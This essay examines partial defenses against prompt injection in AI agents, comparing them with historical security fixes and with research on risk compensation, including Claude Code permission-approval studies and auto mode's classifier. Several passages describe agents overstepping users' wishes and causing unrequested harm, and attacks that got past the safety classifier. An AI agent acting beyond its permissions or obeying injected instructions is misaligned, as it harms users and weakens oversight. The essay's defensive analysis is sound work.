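Making data non-executable blocked one way of exploiting memory errors but left the errors in place, so Narisetty and colleagues overstate its effect when they list it, along with checks on the size of data, as what "fixed" them. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, go further by preventing a program's ordinary code from writing outside the space reserved for it. Google's *Tackling cybersecurity vulnerabilities through Secure by Design* describes investment in these languages as a way to prevent whole classes of flaw. But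 a new language protects only the code that developers write or rewrite in it, so other code still needs the older measures.

### How far the comparison carries

David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterized query. No such fix exists inside the model, because natural language lacks the grammar that makes it possible in SQL. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

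Structural defenses outside the model can do part of what parameterized queries do. CaMeL, for instance, writes its plan before it reads any untrusted data. A website loses no useful function by using parameterized queries, because it never needs a visitor's surname to act as a command. But an office manager who asks an assistant to do what a colleague's email says wants the email's instructions to have an effect, so a similar defense for assistants can block something the user wants.

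The failure of SQL filters is weaker evidence against prompt injection filters than it first appears, because programmers who relied on filtering had a complete and fairly easy alternative. Developers of AI agents have no such alternative. Their position is closer to that of people who maintain old C programs and need partial protection for years while a replacement is unavailable or too expensive.

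The memory case supports some kinds of partial protection more than others, though. A detector that scans emails for planted instructions is more like XSS Auditor, because the attacker can rewrite the text it checks. Revoking an assistant's permission to send mail is more like non-executable memory, because it removes a step that many attacks need. Training a model to resist injection has no close counterpart among these earlier fixes.

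Structural defenses can fail too, and most Content Security Policies failed because site owners made exceptions to keep their sites working or approved sources that attackers could exploit. Agents need exceptions at least as often, and the people who write their rules will face the same pressure to loosen them.

David C worries most about timing. SQL databases had become a core part of many websites before most owners had dealt with injection, and he sees companies building generative AI into their products in the same way. Website owners could at least end the wave of breaches by adopting parameterized queries. A company that gives an agent broad access today may have to withdraw some of that access after its staff have come to depend on it.

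## Whether people take more risk when they feel protected

Vela Nava remarked that developers were slow to fix bugs once Chrome had stopped the attack. This is one of the few direct observations supporting the claim that people take more risk when they feel protected. Economists have studied a similar response in drivers for half a century and still disagree about its size.

### Drivers and seat belts

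In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to install seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The economist Sam Peltzman had a research assistant estimate how many people would have died on the roads without these rules. Comparing that estimate with the actual number of deaths showed no benefit from the rules.

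In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), Peltzman argues that seat belts make crashes less dangerous for drivers, who then drive more recklessly. Holding other factors constant, he found that safety rules had caused more accidents. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) reports that, in Peltzman's analysis, extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the benefit to those inside.

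The psychologist Gerald Wilde later proposed a more general theory, risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behavior to keep the risk they perceive at the level they are willing to accept. If the theory is right, a safeguard that people notice will not reduce harm for long unless it also changes how much risk they accept.

Later studies mostly don't support such complete compensation. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers took somewhat more risk, but that the direct benefit of the devices was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests had found some offsetting but used aggregate data. National totals can't show whether the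 people who got safer cars were the ones who began to drive worse.

One group, Formula One drivers, does seem to have compensated fully for safety improvements by taking more risk. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers know their cars well and gain a great deal from going faster, while an ordinary driver gains a few minutes. People who use AI agents may be closer to the racing drivers in how much they gain, because giving an agent more access can save them hours of work.

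A fix can still reduce successful attacks when people respond to it by taking somewhat more risk. In the office example, with attacks spread evenly, exposure would have to grow by 43% to cancel the email fix. A manager who responded by letting in 20% more untrusted material through every channel would still see 16% fewer successful attacks than before the fix.

### Antivirus software and infected computers

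An experiment with another purpose produced some evidence of risk compensation among computer users. *It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment, which took place in 2010. The researchers offered people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, between one cent and one dollar to download an unknown program and run it for an hour. The program was harmless, but participants could not know that. Of those who viewed the offer, 22% ran the program when offered one cent and 43% when offered a dollar.

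The program also recorded what else was running on each of the 965 computers. Christin and colleagues found malware on 17.6% of the 766 computers with security software and 11.6% of the 199 without it. They suggest that people take more risks because they trust the software to protect them fully, and they cite Peltzman's theory in support.

The association between having security software and having malware is very weak, with a correlation of 0.066, where 1 is perfect. If infections had been spread evenly, about 125 of the protected computers would have had malware instead of about 135, so the finding depends on some ten machines. The researchers identified programs only by name, and they think some of the "security software" was probably malware in disguise, which alone could produce the association. Everyone in the sample had just agreed to run an unknown program, so it leaves out the most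 cautious users.

Risky behavior could also lead people to install antivirus software, since those who have had infections or who visit risky sites have more reason to want it. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU, 2016) quote a user who likes to "poke around on the Internet" and wants something to clean up the results. The presenters read such comments as signs of risk compensation, but this person may have installed the software because of an existing habit.

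Christin and colleagues also made a smaller observation that is more relevant to narrow mitigations. On discussion forums, workers rated the job as legitimate partly because their antivirus software had given no warning. Such software generally detects malware that is already on a list, so the lack of a warning was poor evidence that a new program was safe. These workers treated a limited protection as a general one. Nobody measured how many participants ran the program for that reason.

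### Programmers with AI assistants

Experiments where researchers decide who gets a tool can separate cause from correlation. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 47 people, most of them students, to write code with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. The table shows how many wrote a solution with no security mistakes.

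| Task | With the assistant (33 people) | Without it (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict access to files | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, but on average rated its answers as more secure on all five. Within that group, people who gave insecure answers trusted the assistant more than people who gave secure answers did. But the sample was small, and the difference in security across all tasks was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.056).

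Two larger or more recent studies did not find that assistants make code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) gave 159 developers a web programming task with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Working solutions had average security scores of 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, respectively. The differences were not statistically significant, but they point in the opposite direction from Perry's.

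In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professionals completed one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them produce working code but had no significant effect on security, and none of the solutions was fully secure. Participants recognized that their solution was insecure after eight of the 44 unassisted tasks and three of the 44 assisted ones, but this difference was not significant either. Overconfidence was therefore common with and without Copilot, so the assistant may not have caused it.

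Such experiments last a few hours and could miss slower changes. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 engineers, and raises the possibility that assistants are changing developers' code review habits. With so few participants, it can't show how common this is.

Perry's result would not demonstrate risk compensation even if it were firmly established. A coding assistant is a tool for getting work done, not a safeguard, and the participants who accepted its bad code were overestimating the tool. To demonstrate compensation, researchers would have to add a safeguard that does reduce a risk and then observe people taking more of that risk.

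### What users let agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because most requests are for routine, harmless commands.

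To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This decline looks like habituation, in which people stop reading requests because they have seen so many, whether or not they feel protected. It may also be partly because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. None of the testers was working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users.

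How closely users supervise agents also varies with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often. They also interrupt the agent more, though The Decoder describes that difference as small.

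Growing trust could explain this pattern, but so could more ambitious tasks and product improvements, which The Decoder also mentions. Some users may have just discovered the setting, and others may have left after something went wrong, before they became experienced. The figures show that exposure grows with use, but they don't establish that a feeling of protection is the cause.

### When a new check replaces an old one

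In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Critics worry about this kind of change because the new protection leads people who used to review requests by hand to stop doing so.

In Anthropic's experiment, manual review gave little protection. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 143, all but six of which auto mode also blocked. Someone who reviews requests as these testers did would lose almost no protection by switching to auto mode and would gain a great deal. A careful reviewer might lose more, and Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action.

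Auto mode can also reduce exposure. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic says one customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks. This is nearly the reverse of risk compensation, because a tiresome safeguard had encouraged people to take risks and a more convenient one gave them a safer option. People who argue against partial protections usually overlook such users, who would otherwise have no protection.

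The effect on total harm is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But auto mode lets the agent work for longer without stopping. If people therefore delegate much more, the number of harmful actions could rise even as their share falls. Among business customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more code changes, although more productive users may have been quicker to adopt it.

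None of these studies varied what users read about a protection against prompt injection and then measured what they delegated. An experiment could give office managers the same assistant with different descriptions, then count the accounts and tools each manager connected. One group might read that the assistant "now resists injection by email", and another that the fix covers email but not web pages or shared files. If the first group connected more, the vaguer description would be the likely cause. Comparing both groups with a third that had no fix and knew it would test whether people take more risk when they feel protected.

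### Decisions made for a whole company

Companies can raise exposure much faster than individual users can. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. It says better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing. Its staff also use auto mode almost universally, according to an interview quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026).

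This is a fairly clear case of risk compensation, and Anthropic is open about it. The company weighs the greater potential damage against the work its agents do, and may have judged correctly. The behavior claim would apply only if Anthropic had overestimated its safeguards, and its account doesn't show that it did.

One administrator's decision can also affect hundreds of people. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. If the administrator overestimated auto mode, the mistake would affect every employee's exposure. The old lists may have offered little protection, though, since many Claude Code users had approved rules broad enough to permit almost any command.

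A closed ticket can mislead a company in a similar way. The team that fixes a reported attack usually checks that the attack no longer works and closes the ticket, although a variation may still work.

Retesting with attacks the developer has never seen is a good remedy. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on a separate set it had kept private. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Rerunning only the shared attacks would not have shown how far the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen.

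### Telling people what a fix leaves open

Supporters of partial fixes can reply that bad descriptions cause false assurance, and that developers can prevent it by stating the remaining risk clearly. Studies of security warnings give this reply only limited support. Christin and colleagues randomly made half of the downloads request administrator access, which triggered a warning in newer versions of Windows. The warning had no detectable effect on whether people ran the program.

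A warning about a specific flaw also failed with many developers. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) studied 76 freelancers, most of whom had an assistant rigged to suggest insecure password storage. Warnings, prompts and guidelines increased awareness of security, but 32% of the developers notified about the insecure suggestion still accepted a weak solution, mistakenly believing it was secure.

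People seem to respond better to a specific request than to a general reminder that security matters. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, a study of 80 freelancers, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked some participants to make sure that passwords were stored securely. This significantly improved their code, and also asking them to use AI did not weaken the effect. Mousavi's participants knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but only two of the 44 deliberately raised it with Copilot. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

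If the same holds for agents, telling the office manager that "some risk remains" will probably do little. It would be more useful to name the channels the fix does not cover and ask the manager to keep the bank account disconnected while the assistant reads web pages.

Anthropic's first article on auto mode comes close to this kind of notice. It reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped the user's wishes, calls this "the honest number", and says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. A few months later, Cat Wu of Anthropic said in the interview Willison quotes that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The two statements are compatible, because Wu was talking about attacks and the article about an overeager agent, but a busy manager is more likely to remember Wu's.
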